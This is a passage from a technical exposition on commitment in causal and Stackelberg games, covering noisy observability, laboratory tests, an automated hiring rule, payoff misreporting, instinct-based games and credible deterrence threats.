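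One example shows how a partly visible change can backfire. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each lose 1 if both stay silent and 2 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer loses nothing and the other loses 5. Someone tells Alice that both will go free if both stay silent, then withdraws the offer before Bob chooses. Alice still believes the offer stands, so she sees two equilibria, mutual silence and mutual betrayal. She picks one at random and plays her part in it, while Bob betrays her. Their expected combined payoff is ½ × (−5) + ½ × (−4) = −4.5, compared with −4 if nobody had interfered. The result depends on Alice taking a pointless risk, because even in the game she believes in, betraying Bob is never worse for her than staying silent.

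### Committing in secret

The algorithm needs two stages for a commitment to B. In the first, the game is unchanged, and its solution is the equilibrium (T, L). In the second, do(Π₁ = B) replaces the leader's rule. If the commitment is revealed, the follower chooses in the second stage. The leader is then fixed at B, so the follower plays R and the leader gets 3. If the commitment is hidden, the follower keeps the L it chose in the first stage, and the outcome is (B, L).

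The leader gets 1 in the hidden case, not the 2 that Mishra and colleagues report. Their payoff table gives the leader 1 at (B, L), and their appendix uses the same 1 to calculate the value of a mixed commitment. The leader gets 2 at (T, L), so to get 2 against a follower that plays L, it would have to play T, either because it had secretly committed to T or because its commitment to B had never taken effect. Otherwise the table would need a 2 at (B, L), and T would no longer strictly dominate B.

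A hidden commitment leaves the leader with half the payoff it would have had without committing, and it makes the follower worse off too. The correction matters because a payoff of 2 would make the hidden commitment harmless.

| Commitment to B | Follower plays | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L | 2 | 1 |
| Revealed | R | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden | L | 1 | 0 |
| Faked | R | 4 | 0 |

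The last row reverses the stages. The follower sees a commitment to B and chooses R, and the commitment is then undone before the leader acts. The leader plays T and gets 4. A leader would therefore most like the follower to believe in a commitment that doesn't bind the leader, and a follower that suspects this will want proof that the commitment is binding.

Randomising doesn't help a leader whose commitment is hidden, because T is already the leader's best response to L. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) holds that an agent is not a leader if the follower cannot observe the agent's policy.

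The follower in these calculations suspects nothing. Suppose instead that it thinks the leader has secretly committed to B with probability h, and otherwise plays T. R is then a best response if h is at least 1/3. But if the follower plays R on this suspicion, a leader that hasn't committed gets 4 and one that has gets 3, so the leader does better not to commit. A follower that follows this reasoning through will give a secret commitment no credit. (Visibility in the framework is all or nothing, so modelling a suspicion like this one takes an extra chance variable.)

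### Bagwell's argument

Similar reasoning applies when the follower gets some evidence of the leader's move. Models of commitment usually assume that one agent moves first and that the next sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated these assumptions and concluded that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first-mover advantage.

We can put noise into the two-by-two game by adding a chance variable S, the signal, with an arrow from D₁ into S and another from S into D₂. The leader acts first and can't take its action back. The follower sees S, which matches the leader's action 90% of the time and shows the other action 10% of the time. Both agents know this error rate.

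The only equilibrium in pure strategies is (T, L), as in the game where the follower sees nothing. If the follower expects the leader always to play B, it treats any signal for T as an error and plays R whatever it sees. The leader can then switch to T and get 4 instead of 3, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays B. If the follower expects the leader always to play T, it treats any signal for B as an error and plays L, and the leader has no reason to change.

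The argument doesn't depend on the 10% figure. It holds even if the signal is wrong only once in a million times, because a follower that is already certain of the leader's action will treat any contrary signal as an error. If the signal is never wrong, the follower can't dismiss it as an error, and the leader regains the full advantage of moving first. By the same reasoning, in a version of Stackelberg's market with a finite list of possible outputs, an occasionally wrong signal would reduce the leader's output from 2,000 units to the 1,333 it would produce if the firms chose at the same time.

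A noisy signal and a hidden intervention look different in the mechanised graph. The signal is an object-level variable that both agents know about. Its mechanism, Θ_S, holds the error rate and has arrows into both decision rules, because the error rate matters to both agents' choices. The arrows between Π₁ and Π₂ still run in both directions, because nobody has intervened on the leader's rule. The follower discounts the signal because it knows what the leader has an incentive to do. When a commitment is hidden, an intervention has replaced the leader's rule, but the follower still responds to the old one, a mistake it would correct if it knew about the intervention.

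Bagwell's leader is therefore bound in a weaker sense than a leader that fixes Π₁. It can't take back its action, but it is free to choose either action until it acts. If it could visibly fix its rule at B, the follower would play R without needing the signal, and the leader would get 3 at any error rate.

### Equilibria in which the signal still counts

Bagwell's conclusion concerns pure equilibria. van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that it depends entirely on this restriction. They show that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. If the leader sometimes plays T, a signal for T might be right, so the follower can't ignore it.

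The leader randomises, so it must be indifferent between T and B. Playing B lowers its payoff by 1, and R gives it 2 more than L, so the follower has to be 50 percentage points more likely to play R when the leader plays B than when it plays T. With a 10% error rate, a signal for B is 80 points more likely after B than after T (90% against 10%). The follower's probability of playing R must therefore be 0.5/0.8 = 5/8 higher after a signal for B than after a signal for T. If it always plays R after a signal for B, it plays R with probability 3/8 after a signal for T.

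The follower, in turn, has to be indifferent after a signal for T. It is indifferent when it thinks T has probability 2/3. If the leader plays T with probability p, this requires

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)) = 2/3,

which gives p = 2/11. A leader that plays B then faces R with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 3/8 = 0.9375 and gets 1 + 2 × 0.9375 = 2.875. Playing T also gives it 2.875.

In another mixed equilibrium, the leader nearly always plays T. The follower always plays L after a signal for T and is indifferent after a signal for B.

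| Equilibrium | Leader plays T | R after signal for B | R after signal for T | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | always | never | never | 2 | 1 |
| Mostly T | 18/19 | 5/8 | never | 2.125 | 0.95 |
| Mostly B | 2/11 | always | 3/8 | 2.875 | 1.64 |

So when the signal is wrong one time in ten, the leader's best equilibrium gives it only an eighth of a unit less than the 3 it gets when the follower sees B for certain. For a general error rate ε, the leader gets 3 − ε/(1 − 2ε), or 2.99 when ε is 1%. The equilibrium disappears when ε exceeds 1/4, because the signal is then too weak to make the follower's behaviour differ enough between B and T. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, found the same limit numerically in Bagwell's example, where the leader's payoffs are those of the two-by-two game plus 2. The equilibrium with a high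 probability of commitment exists there as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time.

*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the reply to games with many leaders and followers. If the payoffs have no coincidental ties, at least one outcome that sequentially rational players could reach without noise has equilibria close to it when the noise is small.

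It is harder to explain why the agents should end up in that mixed equilibrium. The pure equilibrium also exists, and in it each agent would lose by deviating. In the mixed one, a follower that sees the signal for T is indifferent between L and R, so its own payoffs give it no reason to choose R exactly three times in eight. van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory for selecting among equilibria, and it selects the one near the Stackelberg outcome. In the two-by-two game, both agents also do better there than in the pure equilibrium. But in Stackelberg's market, the follower earns less than it would if the firms chose at the same time, so it would prefer the equilibrium in which it ignores the signals.

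### Noise about the rule

A follower may know the leader's rule and have a noisy signal of the action, or it may have only noisy information about the rule. These two cases affect the leader differently.

If the leader can visibly fix Π₁ and the follower also sees the 90% accurate signal of the action drawn, the leader's best rule is to play T with probability 2/11. This is the highest probability at which the follower is still willing to play R after either signal. With ties broken in its favour, the leader gets 3 + 2/11 ≈ 3.18. That is less than the 3.67 it would get if the follower learned nothing about the draw, but more than the 2.875 it gets in the mixed equilibrium, where it plays T with the same probability. The leader does worse in that equilibrium because it is free to switch, so the follower has to answer signals for T with L often enough to deter it from always playing T.

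*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies the case where the follower is sure that the leader has committed to some mixture but has to infer which one from a limited number of plays. Suppose the follower in the two-by-two game sees ten plays and best-responds to the share of T among them, so it plays L if it has seen T at least seven times. If the leader commits to T with probability 2/3, this happens 56% of the time. Each L lowers the leader's payoff by 2, so the leader expects 3.67 − 2 × 0.56 = 2.55, which is less than the 3 it would get by committing to B. If it commits to T with probability 0.35, the follower sees that many Ts less than 3% of the time, and the leader expects 3.30. The leader's best commitment against a follower that knows the odds exactly is therefore a poor one against a follower that has to estimate them, and the leader should leave a margin that shrinks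 as the follower sees more plays.

An attacker watching a patrol may see only part of what the defender does. The usual leader-follower solution suits a defender whose actions are all observable over time, and an equilibrium without commitment suits one whose actions cannot be observed. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) considers the case in between, where defenders can commit only to the aspects of their actions that an attacker can observe.

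### How sure the follower has to be

Bagwell's argument requires a follower that is certain what the leader will do before seeing any signal. In a pure equilibrium this belief is also correct, so the follower learns nothing from a signal. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, think this certainty is unrealistic. Real followers have some doubt about whether a leader is rational, what it wants or what it believes, so they have a reason to look at the signal, and this gives the leader a reason to commit.

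A noisy signal is worth having only if the follower's doubt is large enough compared with the noise. With a 10% error rate, a follower does best to act on the signal if its prior probability of T is between 2/11 and 18/19. Suppose a fifth of all leaders always play T, perhaps because they haven't understood the game, and the follower expects the rest to play B. It will then play R after a signal for B and L after a signal for T. The other leaders get 2.8 from B and 2.2 from T, so they do play B, without randomising. At a 1% error rate, it would be enough if 2% of leaders always played T. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer write that even the slightest uncertainty gives information some value, which is true only if the follower can see the action exactly.

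They also study a follower that sees the leader's action either perfectly or not at all. The follower knows which has happened, but the leader knows only the odds. In their market example, the leader earns 6 without commitment and 7 with it, and a pure equilibrium with commitment exists if the follower sees the action at least three-quarters of the time. In the two-by-two game, the threshold is one half. If the follower sees the action with probability v and otherwise assumes B, a leader that switches from B to T gets 2v + 4(1 − v) instead of 3, so switching doesn't help when v is at least 1/2. The leader can therefore keep its whole advantage even if the follower misses its move nearly half the time.

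This is a much larger imperfection than a one-in-a-million error, but it does less damage because a follower that sees the action can't dismiss it. Bagwell's result depends on every signal being possible after every action. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) drops this condition in a duopoly where each signal rules out outputs too far from it. The first-mover advantage then returns if the noise is small enough.

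The difficulty returns if the follower must pay a small cost to observe the leader's action. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, including Stackelberg's, equilibrium payoffs are then the same as if the action were unobservable. A follower that is sure of the action won't pay to see it, and a leader that isn't observed has no reason to stick to the action it would commit to. The two-by-two game also has a mixed equilibrium in which the leader still gets 3. If looking costs a small amount c, the leader plays T with probability c, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays R. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value in general if the agents are not fully rational, for example if they choose better actions more often than worse ones but not always.

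### Laboratory tests

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested whether people reason as Bagwell's followers do. Students at Humboldt University in Berlin played a game almost identical to the two-by-two game. The leader's payoffs were the same numbers multiplied by 1.60 German marks, but the follower's were different. The follower earned 2.40 marks if it went along with the leader's commitment and 4.80 in the equilibrium without commitment, so followers stood to lose if the leader's advantage survived.

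In each of three sessions, 20 leaders and 20 followers played five rounds, and nobody met the same opponent twice. In the two sessions with noise, the leader put their decision in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true decision or the false one on the outside. The follower wrote down their answer before opening the envelope. Both players knew the error rate and learned the result after each round. A fourth session, with 11 leaders and 11 followers, ran for ten rounds. The table shows how many leaders chose the action that corresponds to B.

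| Error rate | Leaders | First round | Last round | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 15 | 14 | 77% |
| 1% | 20 | 13 | 19 | 83% |
| 10% | 20 | 7 | 14 | 51% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 | 71% |

With 10% noise, most leaders at first played as Bagwell's argument predicts, but with experience they changed, and by the last round they committed about as often as leaders whose moves were perfectly visible. The 1% error rate didn't discourage commitment at all. Huck and Müller suspect that players in the noise-free games grew bored, since several leaders gave up the better action for no apparent reason. In the pure equilibrium, a follower who sees the signal for commitment should treat it as an error, but followers did so in only 16 of 212 cases. The journal version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, published in 2000, likewise finds no support for Bagwell's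 result among experienced players.

The support for the mixed equilibrium is weaker. With 10% noise, it predicts that 90% of leaders commit in this game, and Huck and Müller could not reject that figure for the last round, when 9 of 11 did. But with only 11 leaders, they could not have rejected many other figures either. Followers also saw too few signals that the leader had not committed to show whether they randomised after such signals, as the equilibrium requires.

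Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's account fits at least as well. Leaders in the ten-round session failed to commit 29% of the time. With these payoffs and a 10% error rate, a follower should believe the signal whenever that share is between 10% and 90%. Followers who believed the signal were therefore responding well to the leaders they met. Against such followers, a leader's expected payoff was 4.48 marks from committing and 3.52 from not committing, so leaders had good reason to learn to commit.

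The tests were small, with only one session for each row of the table. Players in a session kept meeting one another's former opponents, so their later choices were not independent. They also knew the exact error rate and quickly found out whether each signal had been right, which helped them learn how far to trust it. Huck and Müller expected that play might settle somewhere between the Stackelberg outcome and the outcome without commitment if players had more than two actions.

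## An employer that commits to an automated hiring rule

A commitment can also help a leader that lacks information about its followers, by giving them a reason to reveal it through their behavior. Spence's job-market game is an example if the firm hires through an automated system that has data on education but not temperament. The payoffs are as before. A worker gains 5 from a job, and going to university lowers the payoff by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one and −1 for rejecting a hard one.

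With both types equally likely, a firm that hires everyone has an expected payoff of ½ × 3 + ½ × (−2) = 0.5. The firm also gets 0.5 in all three kinds of equilibrium described earlier. If it could see temperaments, it would hire only hard workers and get 1.5.

### How the two rules depend on each other

Mishra and colleagues draw the game as the graph below, in which agent 1 is the worker, agent 2 is the firm, and X is the worker's temperament.

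| Node | What it holds | Arrows into it from |
|---|---|---|
| X | the worker's temperament | Θ_X |
| D₁ | whether the worker studies | X, Π₁ |
| D₂ | whether the firm hires | D₁, Π₂ |
| U₁ | the worker's payoff | X, D₁, D₂, Θ₁ |
| U₂ | the firm's payoff | X, D₂, Θ₂ |
| Π₁ | the worker's decision rule | Θ_X, Θ₁, Π₂ |
| Π₂ | the firm's decision rule | Θ_X, Θ₂, Π₁ |

No arrow runs from X to D₂, because the firm can't see the temperament. There is also no arrow from D₁ to U₂, because the firm doesn't benefit from the degree itself. The firm's rule matters to the worker because it determines the chance of getting a job with and without a degree.

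The worker's rule matters to the firm because it determines what the firm can infer about temperament from a degree. If only hard workers study, a degree proves that its holder is hard-working, but if everyone studies, it proves nothing. In the graph, Π₁ and X both have arrows into D₁, so observing D₁ opens the path from Π₁ through D₁ and X to U₂. The worker's rule also determines how often the firm sees a degree. If nobody studies, any treatment of graduates is a best response.

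Mishra and colleagues describe two ways for an outsider to remove the firm's dependence on the worker's rule without changing the firm's own rule. The outsider can send every worker to university or hide the worker's education from the firm. In both cases the firm can no longer tell applicants apart, so it does best to hire everyone and gets 0.5. An outsider could also fix the firm's rule directly, such as by forcing it to reject everyone. Mishra and colleagues consider this contrary to the spirit of mechanism design, which tries to shape a game so that agents choose the desired behaviour themselves. That objection doesn't apply to a firm that fixes its own rule.

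A firm that commits to a hiring rule deletes all three arrows into Π₂ but leaves the arrow from Π₂ to Π₁, through which the worker responds to the rule. The arrow from D₁ to D₂ also remains, so the firm can still treat graduates differently under its rule. The firm is the leader even though it acts last, because it fixes its rule before the worker chooses.

### The best rule to commit to

Mishra and colleagues don't calculate the firm's best commitment, but it follows from their published payoffs. Suppose the firm hires graduates with probability g and other applicants with probability n. A worker whose studies cost c expects 5g − c with a degree and 5n without one, so studying is worthwhile if g − n is at least c/5. That threshold is 0.2 for a hard worker and 0.4 for a lazy one. If a hard worker gets the job with probability x and a lazy one with probability y, the firm expects

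½ × (3x − (1 − x)) + ½ × (−2y) = 2x − y − 0.5.

The firm's payoff then depends on the gap between g and n:

- If the gap is below 0.2, nobody studies. The firm gets n − 0.5, which is at most 0.5.
- If the gap is between 0.2 and 0.4, only hard workers study. The firm gets 2g − n − 0.5, so it should set g as high and n as low as the gap allows. With g = 1 and n = 0.6, it gets 0.9.
- If the gap is above 0.4, everyone studies. The firm gets g − 0.5, which is at most 0.5.

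The best commitment is therefore to hire every graduate and 60% of the other applicants. The table shows what happens at other values of n when the firm hires every graduate, with ties broken in the firm's favour.

| Share of non-graduates hired | Who studies | Firm's payoff | Hard worker's payoff | Lazy worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | nobody | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | nobody | 0.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
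| 80% | hard workers | 0.7 | 4 | 4 |
| 70% | hard workers | 0.8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 60% | hard workers | 0.9 | 4 | 3 |
| 50% | everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0% | everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |

A 60% chance of a job is worth 3 to a lazy worker, the same as studying and being sure of the job. In effect, the firm offers lazy workers a chance of a job so that they won't imitate hard workers. The firm loses a lot by hiring lazy workers, but it still turns away 40% of them, which makes its expected payoff ½ × 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 higher than if it hired everyone.

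If the firm hires exactly 60% of non-graduates, a lazy worker is indifferent about studying. If lazy workers do study, the firm falls back to 0.5, so it would be safer to hire 61% and accept 0.89. A firm that slightly overestimates how much lazy workers dislike university also falls back to 0.5. A similar mistake in the two-by-two game left the leader worse off than if it had never committed, but here the firm only loses what it would have gained by committing.

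Whether the commitment hurts workers depends on which equilibrium it replaces. If everyone would otherwise have studied, hard workers still get 4 and lazy ones still get 3. The firm's gain comes from the university costs that lazy workers no longer pay. Those workers are no better off, because they now sometimes fail to get the job. If nobody would have studied, a hard worker loses 1 and a lazy one loses 2.

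An employer can find the best rule by hand when there are two types of worker, but finding the best rule to commit to against many private types is NP-hard in general.

### The price of the rule

A firm that hasn't committed to this rule would not follow it. Only lazy workers apply without a degree, so the firm knows that it gets −2 from hiring such an applicant and 0 from rejecting them. If it could surprise the workers by rejecting everyone without a degree, it would get 1.5. But lazy workers who foresee this expect 0 without a degree and 5 − 2 = 3 with one, so they go to university too. The firm then can't tell the applicants apart, hires them all and gets 0.5.

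To get 0.9, the firm must therefore be willing to hire people it knows to be bad hires. The rule is the best one available before workers decide whether to study, but following it is against the firm's interest each time someone applies without a degree. The firm then regrets the rule, even though its preferences haven't changed and it hasn't had bad luck. It knew from the start that these applicants would be lazy.

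Stackelberg's leader would also like to change its mind once the follower has chosen, but it can't if it has already made its 2,000 units. The hiring firm, however, makes a new decision after each worker's choice. Automating that decision helps it commit only if nobody can reprogram or overrule the system, and how to enforce that is a separate problem.

The commitment doesn't have to be perfect if workers know how imperfect it is. Suppose the firm sets its system to hire 80% of non-graduates, but a manager overrules a quarter of its decisions to hire them. The chance of a job without a degree is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, and the firm still gets 0.9. The firm can compensate by setting a higher hiring rate as long as the manager overrules no more than 40% of these decisions. Beyond that, even a system set to hire every non-graduate would leave them with less than a 60% chance, and lazy workers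 would study.

Workers also have to know the rule. If they expect the firm to hire everyone, nobody studies. If the firm then secretly hires only 60% of applicants without degrees, it turns away as many hard workers as lazy ones and gets a payoff of 0.1.

The firm has the opposite regret when hard workers make up less than a third of applicants. With the same payoffs, its best rule is then to hire 40% of graduates and nobody else. Lazy workers gain nothing by studying under this rule, so every graduate is hard-working, but the firm still has to reject 60% of them. Each rejection lowers its payoff by 4, from a gain of 3 to a loss of 1. If a fifth of workers are hard-working, the rule gives the firm 0.12, compared with −0.2 in equilibrium.

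### Followers that misreport what they want

The 60% figure depends on how much lazy workers dislike university, which the firm must find out. Workers who know how the firm will use this information may have a reason to mislead it.

Chen, Deng and Li (2022), in *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*, study this problem in game trees where every move is visible. The follower first reports a payoff for each possible outcome. The leader believes the report and makes the commitment that would be best if it were true. The report represents what a leader might learn by watching the follower's behaviour, so the follower has to act as if the report were true. In one of their examples, the follower gets 3 by reporting honestly and 4 by misreporting.

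In the two-by-two game, the follower can gain by understating its payoff. An honest follower gets 0.67, because the leader plays T as often as it can while the follower is still willing to play R. Suppose the follower claims that (B, R) is worth only 0.01 to it instead of 2. The leader then thinks the follower will switch to L if it plays T more than about 1% of the time, so it commits to playing B almost always. The leader gets 3.01 instead of 3.67, losing nearly everything it gained by randomising, and the follower's true payoff rises to 1.98.

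Chen and colleagues prove that when the leader can commit only to pure strategies, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value. This is the payoff the leader could guarantee itself against an opponent that cared only about hurting it. The follower reports payoffs that make it look like such an opponent, except that it also likes the outcome it is aiming for. The leader then expects no more than its maximin value otherwise, so it settles for that outcome. Finding the best misreport takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

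The leader has less power over the outcome than a follower that misreports. To steer an honest follower to an outcome, the leader must make sure that the follower has no better option at any of its decisions along the way, whereas a misreporting follower only has to check that the outcome gives the leader its maximin value in the whole game. If the leader can randomise at each of its moves, the conditions for a successful misreport are more complicated, but the follower can still do at least as well as when the leader commits to pure strategies.

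The theorem doesn't cover the hiring game, because the firm never sees the worker's temperament, but workers there could gain in a similar way. If lazy workers convinced the firm that university lowers their payoff by 1.1 instead of 2, it would raise the share of non-graduates it hires to 78%. Their payoff would rise from 3 to 3.9 and the firm's would fall to 0.72. Hard workers could hurt the firm even more by claiming that university lowers their payoff more than it lowers lazy workers'. The firm would then be unable to separate the two types and could do no better than hire everyone without asking for a degree. All workers would get 5 and the firm would get 0.5, which is also its maximin value.

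This would be difficult in practice. Chen and colleagues assume a single follower that can report whatever it likes without penalty. A firm would learn about its applicants from what many of them do, so a hard worker could mislead the firm only by skipping university while the firm was still gathering data. Under the 60% rule, this would lower the worker's payoff by 1, and later applicants would get most of the benefit. Chen and colleagues suggest that a leader is most likely to miss such behaviour when it deals with huge numbers of followers at once. They give the example of online shops that set personal prices, whose customers have begun to respond by changing credit cards.

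### Games in which agents have instincts

*Counterfactual Rationality* (Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim, 2025) proposes an alternative to the causal game, called the causal normal-form game. Each agent has an instinct, meaning the choice it would make without deliberating, and hidden circumstances can affect both the instinct and the payoffs. An agent can follow its instinct, ignore it and choose an action as in ordinary game theory, or consider it before deciding what to do, and perhaps do the opposite.

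An instinct can be useful if it carries information that the agent has no other way to get. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, hidden circumstances such as the competence of the defence affect the sentences. If the prisoners' instincts are always right about these circumstances, both go free by following them. If their instincts are always wrong, following them leads to an average sentence of about 2.4 each, but both go free by doing the opposite. The ordinary payoff table is the same in both cases, with an equilibrium sentence of 1.9 each, so an analyst who looked only at the table couldn't tell them apart. In the hiring game, a manager's first impression of an applicant would be useful if it tracked temperament, but a firm that commits to a rule based only on education gives up the chance to use it.

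Agents in this framework first choose which of these ways of deciding they can use, and that choice can work as a commitment. In one example, player 1 gets 0 in equilibrium if it can only follow or ignore its instinct. If it can also do the opposite of its instinct, that is its best action whatever player 2 does, so player 2 ignores its own instinct and both get −1. Player 1 is therefore better off giving up the extra option. But once player 2 is following its instinct, player 1 could get 2 by using that option. Maiti and colleagues describe an agent as "forgetting" such options. This has the same effect as the firm's commitment only if the agent can't remember them later and the other player knows that.

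*Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (Thumm, 2026) extends the framework to leaders and followers. The leader chooses a way of deciding and an action, and the followers respond after seeing the action alone, the action and how the leader chose it, or a noisy signal. Thumm compared the results with the ordinary Stackelberg solution in 50 randomly generated games and in 50 runs of five kinds of game designed to favour instinct. The agents' total payoff was the same in all 100. Leaders followed their instincts in 96% of cases, but this led them to the same actions that deliberation would have. There was also no difference in a simulation of 240 procurement contracts.

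Thumm explains that followers respond to the leader's action and have no reason to care how the leader chose it. The explanation may seem circular, since the solution concept assumes best responses from the start. Thumm replies that the argument is meant to show that any concept based on mutual best responses is incompatible with gaining an advantage from causal reasoning.

The tests support a narrower conclusion. Thumm's followers move after the leader has acted, so they can learn all they need to know from the action. In the hiring game, the worker must choose before the firm acts and can respond only to the firm's rule, which is why committing to the rule is valuable. Under Thumm's explanation, an instinct counts as good if it picks the action deliberation would have picked. Such an instinct gives the leader no new information, unlike the instincts in the prisoner's dilemma of Maiti and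 colleagues.

Instincts that do carry information can help in sequential games too. In *Sequential Causal Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim (2026) tested their own sequential version on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting, and let players' body language reveal something about their cards. Agents that could act on their intuitions about body language won steadily against agents that played the standard equilibrium strategy, which ignores it. Maiti and Bareinboim did not compare their agents with a Stackelberg leader. The winning agents also had information that their opponents weren't allowed to use. An ordinary causal game could represent this information as a chance variable with an arrow into the player's decision, and a player choosing a best response would then use it as well.

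## A threat to retaliate, and what makes it binding

A defender that threatens to retaliate acts after the follower it wants to influence, like the firm that commits to a hiring rule. The firm has to apply its rule to every applicant, but the defender never has to carry out a threat that works.

Suppose an attacker first decides whether to attack. If it does, the defender sees the attack and either concedes or retaliates.

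| Outcome | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2 | 0 |
| Attack, then concession | 0 | 1 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −1 | −2 |

The game has two pure equilibrium outcomes. In one, the attacker attacks and the defender concedes, and each would do worse by changing its policy alone. In the other, the defender's policy is to retaliate against any attack, and the attacker stays away. The attacker would get −2 instead of 0 by attacking, and the defender can't gain by changing a policy it never has to use.

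In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules out the second equilibrium. It requires the agents' policies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that one can solve on its own. The defender's decision after an attack is one such subgame. The defender gets 0 by conceding and −1 by retaliating, so its best choice is to concede, and the attacker can expect this. The threat to retaliate is therefore non-credible, and the only subgame-perfect outcome is an attack followed by a concession.

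### Finding empty threats in the graph

In the causal game, the attacker's decision A has an arrow to the defender's decision D, and both decisions have arrows to both payoffs. If the agents choose best responses, arrows also run both ways between their decision rules, Π_A and Π_D. The attacker's rule matters to the defender only because it determines whether the defender will have to respond. If the attacker never attacks, every response is a best response, including retaliation, so the empty threat depends on the arrow from Π_A to Π_D.

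To find subgames, Hammond and colleagues use a narrower test of which mechanisms matter, which they take from Koller and Milch. It ignores how often an agent will face a decision and asks only what matters to the agent once it does. Under this test, the arrow from Π_A to Π_D disappears. A subgame is then built around a set of variables that meets two conditions:

- The set includes every variable whose mechanism matters to a decision in the set.
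- It includes every variable on a directed path between two of its members.

The variables outside the set take fixed values that some choice of policies could produce. The defender's decision and payoff meet both conditions, so they form two subgames, one in which the attacker has attacked and one in which it hasn't. In the subgame with an attack, the defender's only best response is to concede.

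A causal game can have more subgames than the game tree of the same situation. In a tree, a subgame starts at a single point, includes everything that follows, and can't separate points that look the same to the player who moves there. Hammond and colleagues change the job-market game so that the firm cares about a worker's education but not about temperament. The firm still can't see temperament, so the tree has no subgame smaller than the whole game. The graph has three smaller sets of variables that one can solve separately, because temperament no longer affects the firm's payoff once education is known.

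The same thing happens in the deterrence game if the attacker has a private motive that affects only its own payoff. The defender can't tell which motive prompted an attack, so the tree has no smaller subgame, and the threat to retaliate passes Selten's test. In the graph, the defender's decision and payoff still form a subgame, so the threat fails the test.

Stricter tests can reject the threat on the tree too. One is trembling-hand perfection, which requires that a policy still make sense if the other agents occasionally make mistakes. Attacks then sometimes happen, so a defender who plans to retaliate would sometimes have to do it, which is worse for the defender than conceding. Hammond and colleagues prove that this test gives the same results on trees and graphs. The advantage of the graph is that a simpler test is enough to reject the threat, and solving a game one subgame at a time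 also takes less computation.

### How much retaliation is enough

If the defender commits to retaliating, written do(Π_D = retaliate), the attacker expects −2 from attacking and stays away, so the defender gets 2 instead of 0.

The defender can deter an attack without making retaliation certain. If it retaliates with probability r, the attacker expects (1 − r) − 2r = 1 − 3r from attacking, which is no more than 0 when r is at least 1/3. At exactly 1/3 the attacker is indifferent, so a cautious defender would choose a slightly higher probability.

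If nothing goes wrong, every r from 1/3 to 1 gives the defender a payoff of 2. Schelling (1980) explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* why the smallest sufficient threat can still be the best one. Someone who promises more than necessary gives up too much when the promise works, whereas an excessive threat does no harm to the person making it when it works, because it doesn't have to be carried out. But a threat can fail if the defender misjudged the attacker's payoffs, the attacker didn't receive the message, or the attacker had already bound itself to attack.

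Suppose an attack happens by mistake with probability P, however large the threat. The defender then expects

2(1 − P) − P × r.

With an error rate of 10%, the defender's expected payoff is 1.77 if the probability of retaliation, r, is 1/3, and 1.70 if retaliation is certain. The mistaken attacks lower the payoff by 0.2 in both cases. Retaliating against them lowers it by another 0.03 in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

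The difference is larger if retaliation harms the defender more. If retaliating gave the defender −30 instead of −1, a threat of certain retaliation would be worth 1.8 − 3 = −1.2, which is worse than the 0 the defender gets with no threat. Retaliating with probability 1/3 would still be worth 0.8. With these numbers, only threats with r below 0.6 are worth making.

The calculation assumes that a larger threat doesn't prevent any more attacks, which Schelling calls a somewhat special assumption. Attackers may differ in how much they want to attack, as burglars do. Suppose one attacker in ten gains 2 instead of 1 from a concession, so deterring it takes r = 1/2. If there are no mistakes, the defender gets 2 by choosing r = 1/2 and only 1.77 by choosing r = 1/3.

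Retaliation can also happen by accident when nobody has attacked, as when a watchdog bites an innocent visitor. Schelling considers the case where the risk of such an accident is proportional to r. Suppose the risk is 5% for a threat of certain retaliation, and an accident leaves the defender with −1. The defender's expected payoff is then 1.85 with that threat and 1.95 with the smallest threat that deters an attack.

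A defender that is free to choose after an attack will always concede, rather than retaliate a third of the time, because conceding is always better for it. A threat that it *may* retaliate is therefore weak if it only means that the defender hasn't decided. Schelling's answer is "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the final outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. His main example is a limited war, which could grow into a general war through an accident, a panic or a misunderstanding even if neither side wanted one. In the graph, a chance variable with an arrow from A replaces the defender's decision, so the defender can no longer back down.

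If a government creates a one-in-twenty risk of general war and its enemy goes ahead anyway, there are still nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding war. The threat also keeps its force if nothing happens, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. But a government can't set this risk as precisely as the formula requires. Schelling notes that it can't simply announce that its readiness for all-out war has risen from 2% to 7%. It has to do something that makes the situation harder to control, and both sides must then guess the odds.

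### A published deterrence diagram

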